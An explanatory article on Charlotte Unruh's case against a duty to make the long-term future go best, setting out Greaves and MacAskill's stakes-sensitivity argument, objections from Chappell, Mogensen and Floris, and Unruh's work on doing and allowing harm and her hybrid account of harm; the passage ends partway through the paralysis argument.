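# Charlotte Unruh's case against a duty to make the far future go best

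## Unruh and the argument she opposes

Charlotte Franziska Unruh is a moral philosopher who works on harm, future generations and the ethics of technology. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), at the University of Southampton and received her doctorate in 2021. She then held a postdoctoral position in international relations at the Technical University of Munich, followed by an Early Career Research Fellowship at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and Corpus Christi College. She returned to Southampton in 2024, according to the university, and ScholarLink's directory entry, *Dr. Charlotte Unruh*, lists her as Lecturer in Philosophy.

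In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", chapter 8 of the open-access volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Unruh argues that people have no general moral duty to make the long-term future go as well as possible. Her opponents are the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose chapter is near the front of the same book. An earlier version of their chapter, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), was a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre whose founding director was Greaves. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, lists that paper among the canonical defences of longtermism. Unruh presented her argument again in April 2026 in an online talk, *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best*.

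### What longtermists claim

The book's editors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, define a longtermist as someone who regards positively influencing the long-term future as a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists have in mind thousands or millions of years, whereas people who plan for climate change or poverty usually look decades ahead, perhaps a century.

The case for the view starts from the number of people who could still come to exist, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley describe as astronomical in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They add the moral claim that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens. Even in the smallest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, where humanity never leaves Earth and lasts roughly as long as a typical mammalian species, about a hundred trillion people have yet to live.

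Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, as their benchmark for doing good now. At that rate, $10 billion would save 2.5 million people. They also suppose that $10 billion might lower the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000. With a hundred trillion lives at stake, that would secure a billion lives, 400 times as many as the bednets. The billion is a figure "in expectation", which means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. By far the most likely outcome is that the money makes no difference. This rough calculation also gives a future person's existence the same value as saving someone already alive, which many philosophers dispute. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case holds under several changes to these assumptions, but they list the cost-effectiveness figures among its weakest points.

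They defend something stronger than the editors' definition, namely that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. This strong longtermism comes in two forms. Axiology is the theory of value, which ranks options as better or worse. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in the most important decisions today, the best options are those near-best for the far future. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that, in those decisions, one ought to choose an option near-best for the far future. (Both forms have a further clause, that the far-future benefits of the options in question are much larger than the near-future ones.)

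In this argument, the far future begins a surprisingly long time after the decision, say a hundred years. An option is near-best if it delivers close to the greatest benefit available, and 90 percent of that benefit would be a natural cut-off. The important decisions are how a society or a person spends money that can go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. Greaves and MacAskill judge options by what the decision-maker has reason to believe at the time, so a sensible gamble may have been the right choice even if it fails.

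Most people recognise the gap between the two forms from ordinary life. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger does something better than her neighbour, who keeps both of his, but few would conclude that the neighbour has done wrong.

### An argument for people who are not consequentialists

Consequentialists judge acts only by how good their results are. On the standard version of their view, one ought to do whatever is best, so the deontic claim follows directly from the axiological one. Floris (2026) notes that philosophers have so far discussed longtermism mainly within a consequentialist framework.

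Deontological moral views hold that the rightness of an act does not depend only on how good its results are. A deontologist can grant that the far future holds most of the value at stake and still ask why she has to pursue it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that, without consequentialism, their deontic claim does not follow immediately from their axiological one. They want to show that the deontic claim holds on any plausible moral theory, so they need an argument whose premises a deontologist could accept.

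Deontologists limit the duty to bring about the best results in two ways. A constraint forbids certain acts, such as doing harm, even when they would produce more good. For example, it is wrong to take money from a colleague's coat and give it to a famine charity, however much better the charity would use it. A prerogative permits people not to do what would be best overall. A father may spend Saturday at his daughter's football match even if he would do more good at the food bank.

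People still have a duty of beneficence, which is the duty to help or benefit others. A passer-by who sees an old man fall on the ice has this duty. Deontologists often treat it as an imperfect duty, meaning that a person must help often enough but has latitude over when, how and whom to help. On this view, a man who gives to a hospice every month does nothing wrong when he walks past a lifeboat collection, but he would fail in his duty if he never gave anything to anyone. Unruh disagrees with Greaves and MacAskill largely about how far this latitude extends.

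### From high stakes to a duty

Greaves and MacAskill call their bridge from value to obligation the stakes-sensitivity argument. It runs as follows.

1. When very much good is at stake, no serious constraint applies and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. In the most important decisions people face today, very much good is at stake, no serious constraint applies and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor.
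3. So, in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

Richard Yetter Chappell named the first premise the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle and defends it against Unruh in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. The three lines don't mention the future, which enters through the axiological claim. If the near-best options overall are also near-best for the far future, then anyone who ought to choose a near-best option overall ought to choose one that is near-best for the far future. The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of the two premises or the axiological claim.

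Greaves and MacAskill defend the first premise by stressing how modest it is. It allows that some acts, perhaps torture, can't be justified by any amount of good, and that some permissions, such as the permission to save one's own child, always hold. It implies only that high enough stakes override comparatively minor prerogatives. They point out that readers have long objected that Immanuel Kant ignores the stakes when he forbids lying even to save a friend's life. They add that in wartime people plausibly lose permissions they normally have, such as permission to buy luxuries, to live with their families, and even to stay out of serious danger.

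Greaves and MacAskill also expect resistance from two kinds of deontologist. One denies that tiny benefits to each of a billion people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the examples of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and a citizen deciding whether to vote. Neither would do much for any other single person, but they argue that in at least some cases of this kind the person is clearly required to act, and that the size of the stakes is the natural explanation. They concede in a footnote that nobody in these examples passes up a chance to save many identified people, whereas someone choosing between the near and the far future may have to. This is a sizeable concession, because concern for known people in danger is much of the reason the longtermist's conclusion is hard to accept.

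The other objector appeals to the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong people who would never have existed without it. Large decisions today change who meets whom and therefore who is born. The people in a better future would mostly be different from those who would otherwise have lived, so the decision would not have made them better off. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, he uses this point to suggest that raising well-being in this impersonal way may be the best thing people can do without being obligatory. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who is born, and that most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet alive. Governments plainly ought to act on it still. This is a good answer to anyone who denies all duties concerning the unborn, but a weaker one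 to someone who accepts a duty to stop damaging the climate and denies only a duty to bring about the best future available.

The second premise is easiest to accept when a person has already decided how much to give and is choosing only where to send it. Redirecting a donation breaks no constraint and requires little sacrifice from the donor. They argue that career choice is similar, though the sacrifice can be larger. They are less sure about how much people should give in total, since the argument might seem to require giving away most of what one owns. They answer that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. They also don't think the argument permits atrocities for the sake of posterity, because serious constraints still apply and there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good.

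A different worry is that the case relies on tiny probabilities. If $10 billion lowers extinction risk by one in 100,000, then a $10,000 donation lowers it by one in 100 billion, and it may seem fanatical to base a decision on such a small chance. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail. They tentatively conclude that it does not, and they are more confident about decisions by whole societies than about those of single donors.

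### One gift, two funds

An example with invented figures illustrates the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle. A donor has set aside money for charity and must choose between two funds. Giving to the first will certainly save one life this year. The second works against a danger centuries away, and her gift has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a hundred million people. Giving to the second therefore saves a hundred lives in expectation, though it will almost certainly save nobody.

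Suppose the donor counts every life equally, whatever its date, and ranks the gifts by how much good each is expected to do. The second gift is then a hundred times better than the first, which is nowhere near the best she could do. But this is only a ranking, and she could accept it and still give to the first fund if she thinks that people who give money away may choose which good to do with it.

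Under the principle, she does not have that choice. Greaves and MacAskill set no threshold for "very high" stakes, and they have far larger numbers in mind, but suppose that a difference of ninety-nine expected lives is enough. Giving to the second fund harms and deceives nobody, so no constraint forbids it. She also has no weighty prerogative to do otherwise, because she has already parted with the money and giving to the second fund costs her no more than giving to the first. All the conditions hold, so she ought to give to the second fund rather than save the one life.

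If the first fund had saved ninety-five lives, both gifts would have been near-best and she could have picked either. The principle would not apply if she could support the second fund only by stealing or by leaving her own children without food. But it does not matter when the people live, so she would have the same duty if the hundred million were alive today and her money had the same one-in-a-million chance of saving them. A dispute about the principle is therefore a dispute about beneficence in general, and the far future is the case where the numbers are largest.

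### The premise Unruh rejects

Unruh rejects the first premise, the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle, whereas critics of longtermism often attack the estimates or the use of expected value when the chances are so small. In the passages Chappell quotes from her chapter, she argues that deontologists can reject the premise because they understand the duty of beneficence as limited in principle. Chappell reports that she characterises the idea behind it as "constrained utilitarianism". Utilitarianism is the consequentialist view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Chappell finds the premise "extremely modest". He points out that moderate deontologists already let high enough stakes override even the most serious constraints, and that the principle does not go that far.

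If Unruh is right, better estimates of the size of the future cannot fix the argument. Even if the second gift were a million times better than the first, Greaves and MacAskill would not have shown that the donor has a duty to make it.

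## Why Unruh denies a general duty to do the most good

### What a prerogative is for

Suppose a nurse could spend her free Sunday sorting parcels at a food bank. On one view of beneficence, she has a duty to go unless a prerogative outweighs it. If she is exhausted, her need for rest may outweigh the duty. If she feels fine and has no plans, nothing outweighs it, and it is wrong for her to stay home.

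Unruh calls this view constrained utilitarianism. Anyone who accepts it will find the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle hard to reject. If people may do less than the best only when a personal cost outweighs their duty, they lose that permission when the cost is small and the good at stake is very large.

In passages that Chappell quotes from her chapter, Unruh writes that deontologists can hold that there is "no general duty to make things go best from an impartial perspective". People need not do whatever would be best for others, even when it would require little sacrifice. On her view, the nurse never had an unlimited duty from which a prerogative would have to protect her. The prerogative gives her latitude about helping, so she may stay in this Sunday without an excuse if she helps often enough over the year.

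The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes two responses to the objection that morality is too demanding. Some philosophers weaken the duty to promote the good, while others keep it at full strength and add permissions that weigh against it. Unruh has to weaken the duty. Adding another permission would not help her, because the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle already allows for permissions, and under it high stakes override minor ones.

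Her position also relies on a distinction between requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, and justifying reasons, which can only make it permissible. Suppose a man who has promised to meet a friend at noon passes a stranger whose car has broken down. The stranger's trouble may justify stopping and missing the appointment, even if it would not be wrong to drive on. Chappell suggests that Unruh may accept a reason to do the most good, provided it is only a justifying one. The size of the future would then justify people in spending a great deal on it, but would not oblige anyone to do so.

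### Wiggins's criticism of Ross

Unruh supports the idea of a limited duty by drawing on the English philosopher David Wiggins's criticism of W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that people have several distinct kinds of duty, such as keeping promises, returning kindnesses and making up for past wrongs. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross also listed beneficence, and Wiggins takes him to mean a general duty to promote intrinsic value, other things equal.

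Wiggins thought this was hard to reconcile with Ross's own complaint that utilitarians neglect the "highly personal character of duty". A debtor owes money to the woman who lent it, whatever good the same sum would do elsewhere. Wiggins held that beneficence is personal too. A beneficent person helps one man, rescues another or supports a cause, and does each because it matters in its own way, not simply to increase the amount of good in the world. Wiggins described beneficence as a schema from which more specific duties arise, often as invitations more than demands. These duties depend on her history, on who she is and whom she could help, and on the goals she has already taken up, such as education or music.

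On this view, a large number of expected lives does not create a duty by itself. A longtermist would have to show how those lives affect what a particular person has to do in her situation.

### What the donor may do

On Unruh's view, the donor may give to either fund despite the hundredfold difference in expected lives. Either gift counts towards the donor's duty of beneficence.

Unruh adds that the strength of a justifying reason to aid plausibly depends on a person's commitments, intentions and relationships, "in addition to or instead of the number of interests at stake". A donor who nursed her brother through malaria might therefore have a stronger reason to buy bednets than someone who has never seen the disease. But "in addition to" and "instead of" lead to very different views. If numbers don't matter, a person has no stronger reason to save a million strangers than to save one, which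 is hard to believe. If numbers matter alongside personal ties, a large enough number could presumably outweigh those ties. Unruh's argument would then depend entirely on the claim that such reasons never require anyone to act.

A longtermist could concede that the donor has no duty to give to the far future but say that doing so is still better. Unruh replies that if sacrifices for present and future people both go beyond duty, the size of the future no longer has a clear role. Someone who sets money aside for later generations has apparently just picked one of the permitted ways to meet an imperfect duty.

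This is the weakest step in the passages Chappell quotes. Giving a pint of blood and giving a kidney are both optional, but a kidney does more for its recipient. One of the donor's two gifts can likewise be better than the other because more is at stake. Unruh has a stronger argument if she says that the retreat gives up the claim in dispute, since she can agree that one gift is better and still deny that anyone must make it.

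### Chappell's rescue button

Chappell thinks Unruh's view of beneficence is far too lax, and he tests it with a case in which helping requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning in a pond, and a bystander has his finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. The bystander lifts his finger without pressing the button and explains that he has committed himself to the cause of music, which the rescue would not have advanced. Chappell thinks this is obviously not decent behaviour. He concludes that each person's interests give everyone else at least some reason to help.

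Chappell then adds another button, which supports the arts, and only the first button pressed has any effect. Some people may think the bystander can now choose the arts and let the swimmer drown. But if the rescue button would prevent a genocide, he argues, it would be indecent to choose the arts. The permission to favour one's own causes therefore no longer holds when the stakes are high enough, much as the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle implies.

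The button cases bear directly on duty, so a defender of Unruh has to answer them. The defender can handle the lone swimmer by accepting a specific duty of rescue, which arises because someone is drowning and the bystander can save him with one finger. Wiggins's schema leaves room for duties that depend on a person's situation, and someone can have this duty without having a general duty to do the most good.

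The genocide is harder to accommodate, because the bystander is choosing between two good causes and the right choice seems to depend on the number of people at stake. A defender might say that the victims are in danger and have a claim to rescue, whereas people who would never exist after an extinction have no such claim. That reply would exclude many of the longtermist's largest figures, but not the donor's gift, which might save a hundred million people from a danger they will actually face. The defender would then have to rely on the tiny probability of success or on how remote those people are. She would also have conceded that high enough stakes can sometimes oblige a person to choose one good cause over another, and would need to explain when, so Chappell has the stronger argument here.

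*Compensated altruism and moral autonomy* offers a possible middle way by defending permissions based on autonomy, which let people choose between options with different valuable features. The donor could appeal to such a permission, since saving a known patient and guarding against a distant catastrophe are valuable in different ways. But the article also holds that autonomy is not a reason to reject the view that people constantly face requiring reasons to help distant strangers. A donor who defends her latitude this way therefore gives up Unruh's limit on the duty, and Chappell can again ask whether her permission still holds when the stakes are enormous.

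### The dispute over Wiggins

Chappell also argues that Unruh misapplies Wiggins when she quotes him as saying that beneficence has limits "by its true nature". According to Chappell, Wiggins changed Ross's conception of beneficence in two ways, and the quotation concerns only the second. First, he made beneficence personal, which is the change Unruh needs. Second, he restricted it, so that nobody has any reason of beneficence to commit an atrocity, however good the results. Greaves and MacAskill's principle is compatible with that restriction because it covers only cases where no serious constraint applies. If Chappell reads Wiggins correctly, Unruh has misapplied the quotation, but her argument can do without it because Wiggins does defend the personal conception.

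Chappell's more important claim is that the personal conception, which he accepts himself, does not help Unruh. He thinks utilitarians should care about particular people, and that "promoting value" only summarizes what that care involves. In his view, someone who cares equally about each person and makes sensible trade-offs between them will choose the outcome with the most value.

Chappell extends this to people who may never exist. Parents can have a reason not to conceive a child who would live in misery, and they can act on it for that child's sake even though the child will then never exist. He thinks there could in principle be a matching reason to create happy lives. Many philosophers disagree, because they think that misery counts against creating a life but happiness does not count in its favour.

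### What a good person would ask

Chappell's remaining objection is that duty is the wrong thing to ask about. Good people, he argues, ask which option is most worth choosing once every consideration has its due weight, rather than looking for the least they can get away with. He says it is a mistake to discount a reason merely because it is not a requiring reason. He regards the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle as indisputable when "ought" has this more ambitious sense. He adds that the result would still surprise the many people who assume they have more reason to favour the near term.

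This changes the question, because Unruh denies a duty, and a person can lack a duty to do what she has most reason to do. The wording of the longtermist claim gives Chappell some support, since Greaves and MacAskill explain in an early version of their paper that they mean the "ought" most relevant to guiding action. But they do so to tie the word to what the decision-maker should believe at the time. The wartime cases they use to defend the principle are also examples of duty, so Unruh is attacking a claim they do make.

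Still, Chappell is right that a trustee with a grant to award needs more guidance than being told she may fund either applicant. A defender of Unruh could offer some by pointing out that Wiggins, too, was describing a good person. Someone who has visited the same hospice for twenty years, but would stop if calculations showed that another cause would do more good, seems to lack a virtue. Chappell can answer that loyalty is one more reason to weigh. Chappell and the defender would still disagree about whether equal concern for separate people requires adding up their interests.

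### Mogensen on adding up small benefits

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen objects to adding up. He first notes that "high stakes" needs an independent meaning, because if it just means "high enough to outweigh constraints and prerogatives", the principle is true by definition and settles no actual case. If it means that a lot of value is at stake, he thinks the principle is false.

Mogensen's main example comes from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. Many people think the rescuer ought to save Jones however many viewers would miss the football. But if each viewer's enjoyment is worth something, a large enough audience will enjoy more good in total than Jones loses. On this view, the rescuer ought not to choose the option with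 the most value, however high the stakes. Mogensen points out that the principle fails even if the rescuer is only permitted, rather than required, to save Jones.

One reply is that saving Jones is the better outcome, so the case shows no conflict between duty and doing what is best. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. Sparing a large crowd pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than sparing Jones. Sparing a larger crowd something slightly milder than that would be better still, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If "better than" is transitive, letting the match run is better than saving Jones, provided enough people are watching.

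Mogensen denies that the same chain proves that the rescuer ought to let the match run, because he thinks "ought to do this rather than that" does not carry over from one step to the next in the same way. He uses a case that Johann Frick adapted from Frances Kamm, in which a train is heading for five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, killing her, rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop the train but leave her with a life barely worth living. Yet it is false that you ought to divert the train rather than push her, since being pushed is better for her and worse for nobody.

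Longtermists want to prevent deaths, which are serious harms, but each of the hundred million people in the donor's example gains only a one-in-a-million chance of rescue. That is about the risk of death people accept on a long drive. Someone who compares what each person can expect to gain might conclude that the donor ought to save the one life. Mogensen's reason for rejecting the principle can therefore lead to a stricter verdict than Unruh's, which permits either gift. This argument concerns only how benefits to different people combine, unlike his separate argument from the non-identity problem.

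Chappell has answered an objection of this kind. He finds it hard to see how a larger total could make an outcome preferable without affecting what is worth choosing. He also sees something incoherent in thinking that you ought to do something while hoping that you fail to do it. This is awkward for a rescuer who pulls Jones free but believes that the uninterrupted match would have been better.

### The cost of denying the ranking

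Critics of longtermism can avoid all this by denying that the far-future options are best. In *How to neglect the long term*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson treats longtermism as a claim about which options are best. He argues that critics who reject this ranking on moral grounds alone, regardless of how many future people could be helped, have to give up at least one principle that is hard to deny. He supports this with a series of impossibility results, which are proofs that a group of plausible principles cannot all be true together.

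Unruh, by contrast, can accept that a future person's well-being matters as much as anyone's and that the donor's long-term gift is the better one, because she rejects the inference from "this is best" to "the donor ought to do it". Her view is harder to defend in cases such as the genocide button, where she has to explain how anyone could be free to choose an option that is so much worse.

### Responsibilities to the people who will exist

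Someone can deny a duty to make the future go best and still think we owe future people a good deal. In *On our special relationship with future generations*, a summary of her article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Unruh asks readers to compare future generations with strangers in a faraway galaxy. Present people might affect the lives of both, but they bring only future generations into existence. Unruh thinks this creates a special relationship with special responsibilities.

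Unruh models responsibility for future people on parenthood. On causal accounts of parenthood, the people who caused a child to exist have the main responsibility for protecting it, because a child is helpless without protection. Future people are also vulnerable, because they cannot enjoy an environment that their predecessors have destroyed. Unruh concludes that those who bring them into existence must ensure they have a decent standard of living.

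The analogy is loosest for people in the remote future, because nobody alive today brings them into existence as directly as parents bring a child. Unruh replies that each generation has special duties to the next, so ideally the generations share the work and each does a small part. She makes an exception for urgent dangers, which people alive now must largely deal with themselves. One of her examples is surveillance technology, which could undermine democracy and lock later generations into a dystopia. She favours reforms that build long-term thinking into politics and business, but she wants them to protect the poor and disadvantaged and to address matters beyond the environment, such as public debt and political institutions.

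This responsibility is compatible with Unruh's denial of a duty to do the most good, because a decent standard of living is much less than the best possible future. It also does not obviously oblige anyone to prevent human extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never live, since a responsibility that comes from creating people does not require anyone to create them. But it may give the donor a requiring reason. If the distant danger would deprive a hundred million people of decent lives, her generation may owe them some protection, though not necessarily from her or through this gift.

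Giacomo Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, bases duties to distant people on their own moral status. These are directed duties, so a person who breaks one wrongs somebody in particular. In his main example, people today know that climate change will badly affect those alive in two thousand years, but they spend money that could have reduced the damage on trivial benefits for themselves. A generation born a century later solves the problem, so the distant people never suffer. Floris argues that the present generation has still wronged them, because it failed to take their claims into account when it acted.

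Floris argues that future people can have claims on the living even though they do not exist yet, because they are already "expected persons", whose existence is sufficiently probable. He compares them with the dead, whose wishes we can respect for the sake of the dead themselves. He gives expected persons a lower moral status than people alive today, because being a person is a more valuable property than being an expected one. Their rights are therefore less stringent, other things equal, though some can still override some rights of the living. Floris accepts that this is incompatible with strong longtermism, but he thinks it supports the milder view that the far future is a key moral priority.

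His account has an awkward consequence. If having rights now depends on being likely enough to exist later, a generation that made human extinction much more likely would seem to weaken the claims that people in the far future have against that generation.

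## Doing harm, allowing harm and benefiting people

Unruh limits the duty to help people but defends a strong duty not to harm them. Most of her published work concerns harm. She accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, illustrates the doctrine of doing and allowing harm with two cases. In one, someone pushes a boulder, which rolls over a victim and kills her. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards the victim, and she dies because a bystander who could stop it does nothing. Pushing the boulder needs a much stronger justification than failing to stop it. The bystander might be excused if he was busy saving two other people, but that would not excuse the person who pushed.

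Fiona Woollard, who supervised Unruh's doctorate, distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone does harm if a fact about her behaviour is part of that sequence, and allows harm if the fact is relevant to the sequence but not part of it. Woollard thinks the doctrine of doing and allowing protects people from undue imposition, because others must not harm them and they need not prevent every harm that threatens someone else.

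The best-known objection to the doctrine comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes a reply from Warren Quinn, who held that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act. Two acts with no justification can be equally bad, so Rachels's cases do not refute it. Unruh co-wrote the entry's 2025 revision with Woollard and Frances Howard-Snyder, according to its *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

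### Doing good and preventing it

Unruh (2022) asks in *Doing and allowing good* what people who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing harm should think about good outcomes. On the agency view, the reason to do good is stronger than the reason to allow it, just as a person's own harmful acts count for more than harms she lets happen. On the imposition view, the reason against preventing good is stronger than the reason against failing to do good.

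Unruh defends the imposition view, which fits Woollard's account of the doctrine's purpose. An example from *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2024) shows the view's appeal. Ann posts Bob a birthday present, and Celia intercepts the parcel and keeps it. Celia has interfered with something that was, morally speaking, already Bob's. A neighbour who never thought of buying Bob a present has not benefited him, but has not interfered with him either.

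*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) gives a case that counts against the agency view. You have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people you cannot reach. Clearly you should let the five be saved, even though saving the one would be your own good deed. The case rules out giving one's own good deeds the large extra weight that the doctrine gives to doing harm, though it leaves open a mild agency view on which they count only slightly more.

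The imposition view may also explain why deontologists think the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason for doing an equal amount of good. The extra weight could come from imposing on people, which harmful acts do and ordinary good deeds do not. Shelly Kagan has called it a "mystery" how deontologists could justify this asymmetry. Unruh (2024) answered him in an Oxford talk, *On the Asymmetry Between Doing Harm and Doing Good*, by appealing to the distinctions between doing and allowing harm and between doing and allowing good.

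### People who would not otherwise exist

All this assumes that present people can harm future people, which the non-identity problem puts in doubt. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, explains the problem with Derek Parfit's example of a community choosing between two energy policies. The risky policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries and then leads to a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. But the choice of policy also changes who is born, so the victims would never have existed under the safe policy.

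On the standard account, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The risky policy leaves none of the victims worse off in this sense, so it harms none of them. If an act can wrong someone only by harming her, then the policy wrongs none of them either, which is very hard to believe.

Unruh (2019), in *Can we benefit in non-identity cases?*, points out that the same reasoning applies to benefits. If benefiting people means making them better off than they would have been, a policy that gives distant generations excellent lives does not benefit them. Their lives would then give us little or no reason of beneficence to choose the policy. Unruh finds this conclusion disturbing, although accepting it would be a quick way to dismiss much of the longtermist's case.

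Axel Gosseries, a philosopher who works on justice between generations, responds that the risky policy can be unjust even if it harms nobody. Unruh objects that this still gives distant people less protection. Suppose a second policy carries similar risks, but within a century and to people who will exist whatever we choose. Both policies are unjust, but only the second is also harmful, so there is an extra reason against it. That difference might even justify giving less weight to the well-being of distant generations. Unruh thinks it may be more promising to change the account of harm.

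### The hybrid account of harm

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, begins by distinguishing being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone. Suppose Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al had not. The standard account implies that Tim suffers no harm, because he would have been no better off without Al. Unruh finds this implausible because Tim has a broken nose.

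The two obvious alternatives also fail. If harm means being worse off than before, a child born with a painful condition suffers no harm, because she has never been better off. If harm means being badly off, a brilliant professor suffers no harm when a drug lowers her IQ by a few points. Unruh therefore combines the two. She calls welfare above a neutral level well-being and welfare below it ill-being. A person suffers harm if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

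- she suffers ill-being;
- her well-being is lower than it was before.

She enjoys a benefit if and only if at least one of these holds:

- she enjoys well-being;
- her ill-being is lower than it was before.

In the 2024 paper's slightly different wording, someone suffers harm if she is worse off than she was earlier or has negative well-being. The same people suffer harm under both versions, because anyone whose welfare falls has either lost well-being or ended up below the neutral level.

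The same state can be both a harm and a benefit, as with the professor, who has lost some of her ability but is still very clever. Unruh does not think we can add the two together to get an overall verdict, because they are measured against different baselines.

None of these conditions depends on what would have happened otherwise, so they apply even when a policy changes who is born. The table gives invented welfare levels, where zero is neutral, for four people who exist only because the community chose the risky policy.

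| Person | Welfare | Does she suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult badly injured in the catastrophe | Falls from 60 to −10 | Yes, on both conditions |
| Adult who loses her home | Falls from 60 to 20 | Yes, she has lost well-being |
| Child born afterwards in constant pain | Always −10 | Yes, she suffers ill-being |
| Child born afterwards into a modest life | Always 20 | No |

To show that the community harmed anyone, Unruh also needs the view, from her doctoral thesis, that behaviour can count as harming either because it makes a difference to a harmed state or because it causally contributes to one. The risky policy causally contributes to the injuries, so it can harm the victims even though they would not have existed without it.

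The last row shows a limit of the account. Under the safe policy, a different child might have lived at 60. The difference harms nobody, so an objection to it must appeal to beneficence or justice. The same is true of most of what longtermists hope to gain, since people who never exist are not harmed by missing out on a good life. But the account also implies that a person with a good life enjoys a benefit, even if she would not otherwise have existed. If contributing to a harm can count as harming, then contributing to a benefit can presumably count as benefiting. Unruh therefore cannot say that a better future would benefit nobody, and has to rely on her claim that the duty of beneficence is limited.

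Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg have raised two objections to the hybrid account. In one, a pill raises Cesar's welfare from zero to ten for a while and then leaves it at one. The account implies that he suffers harm when his welfare drops, though the pill has only done him good. Unruh accepts that the drop is a harm but denies that the pill caused it. A headache that returns after a painkiller wears off is bad, she points out, but the painkiller did not cause it. This is a reasonable answer, although it means that people suffer harm whenever a pleasure fades.

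Their other objection is more serious for the energy example, because the catastrophe also kills people. The dead have no level of welfare, so they are neither badly off nor worse off than before. Unruh suggests that death may prevent benefits without being a harm, that a person about to die has already lost the prospect of a longer life, or that death is bad in itself. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with a doctrine whose standard example of doing harm is a killing. She could reduce the problem by appealing to the imposition view, which gives people a strong reason not to prevent good.

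本間 (Honma), in *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討*, a critical study of the hybrid account, argues that Unruh's replies fail and that her two conditions do not describe one and the same thing. Unruh answers the charge of disunity by saying that in both cases something adversely affects the person's actual welfare. That describes the professor well, but it is less clear what it means for a child who has been in pain since birth, unless it just means that her life is going badly.

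### Letting oneself do harm

Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have raised a different problem for the doctrine. It arises when, for example, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and a man will drink from it that afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she will have killed him by poisoning the teapot. Her silence is not a second killing, but by staying silent she lets herself do harm.

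Most people think that if she has time either to warn him or to save two strangers from drowning, she must warn him. This suggests that letting oneself do harm is as serious as doing it. But if two people will drink the tea and she can reach them only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road, most people think she must not drive on. If failing to warn them were as bad as killing them, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, and ought to drive on.

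In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh classes staying silent as an unusual case of allowing harm. She adds that people have special obligations to those they have wronged by putting them at risk. These obligations are strong enough for a poisoner to put her own victim ahead of two strangers, but they don't permit her to kill someone else to protect that victim.

Hanna had considered this solution and rejected it because it seems to leave out future wrongs. Someone whose untreated illness will make her violent in her sleep should buy the medicine even if the money would do more good elsewhere, but she has not wronged anyone yet. Unruh replies that we also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. For example, a woman who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before she goes out, even if donating the fare to an effective charity would save a life.

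Persson also suspects that it is self-indulgent to care more about one's own wrongs than about other people's. Special obligations partly answer this objection, because the poisoner is then concerned with what she owes her victim and not merely with avoiding wrongdoing herself. Unruh thinks the poisoner may leave five strangers to die in order to pour away the tea, even if she is only 75 percent sure that she poisoned it. Presumably she may not do so if enough strangers would die, but Unruh does not settle how much the obligation can outweigh.

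Unruh thinks climate change often has the same structure. Suppose a government pays for coal-fired power stations and, fifty years later, passes up a chance to prevent the damage. The ministers have changed, but the institution is the same, so the government lets itself do harm. It cannot meet its obligations just by keeping its new emissions low. This reasoning is easier to accept for a government than for some other agents she suggests, such as "the global affluent", who may never have decided anything together.

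These obligations can be a strong reason to protect distant generations, but only from dangers the agent has created or will create, so they would not require anyone to deflect an asteroid.

### The paralysis argument

William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that the doctrine has an absurd consequence once we consider the distant effects of our actions. Someone who drives out to buy milk slightly delays other people on the road. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so her trip may lead to the birth of someone who would not otherwise have existed. That person will in turn affect who is born later. Some of these people will cause fatal accidents and others will prevent them, so over the centuries her trip may cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

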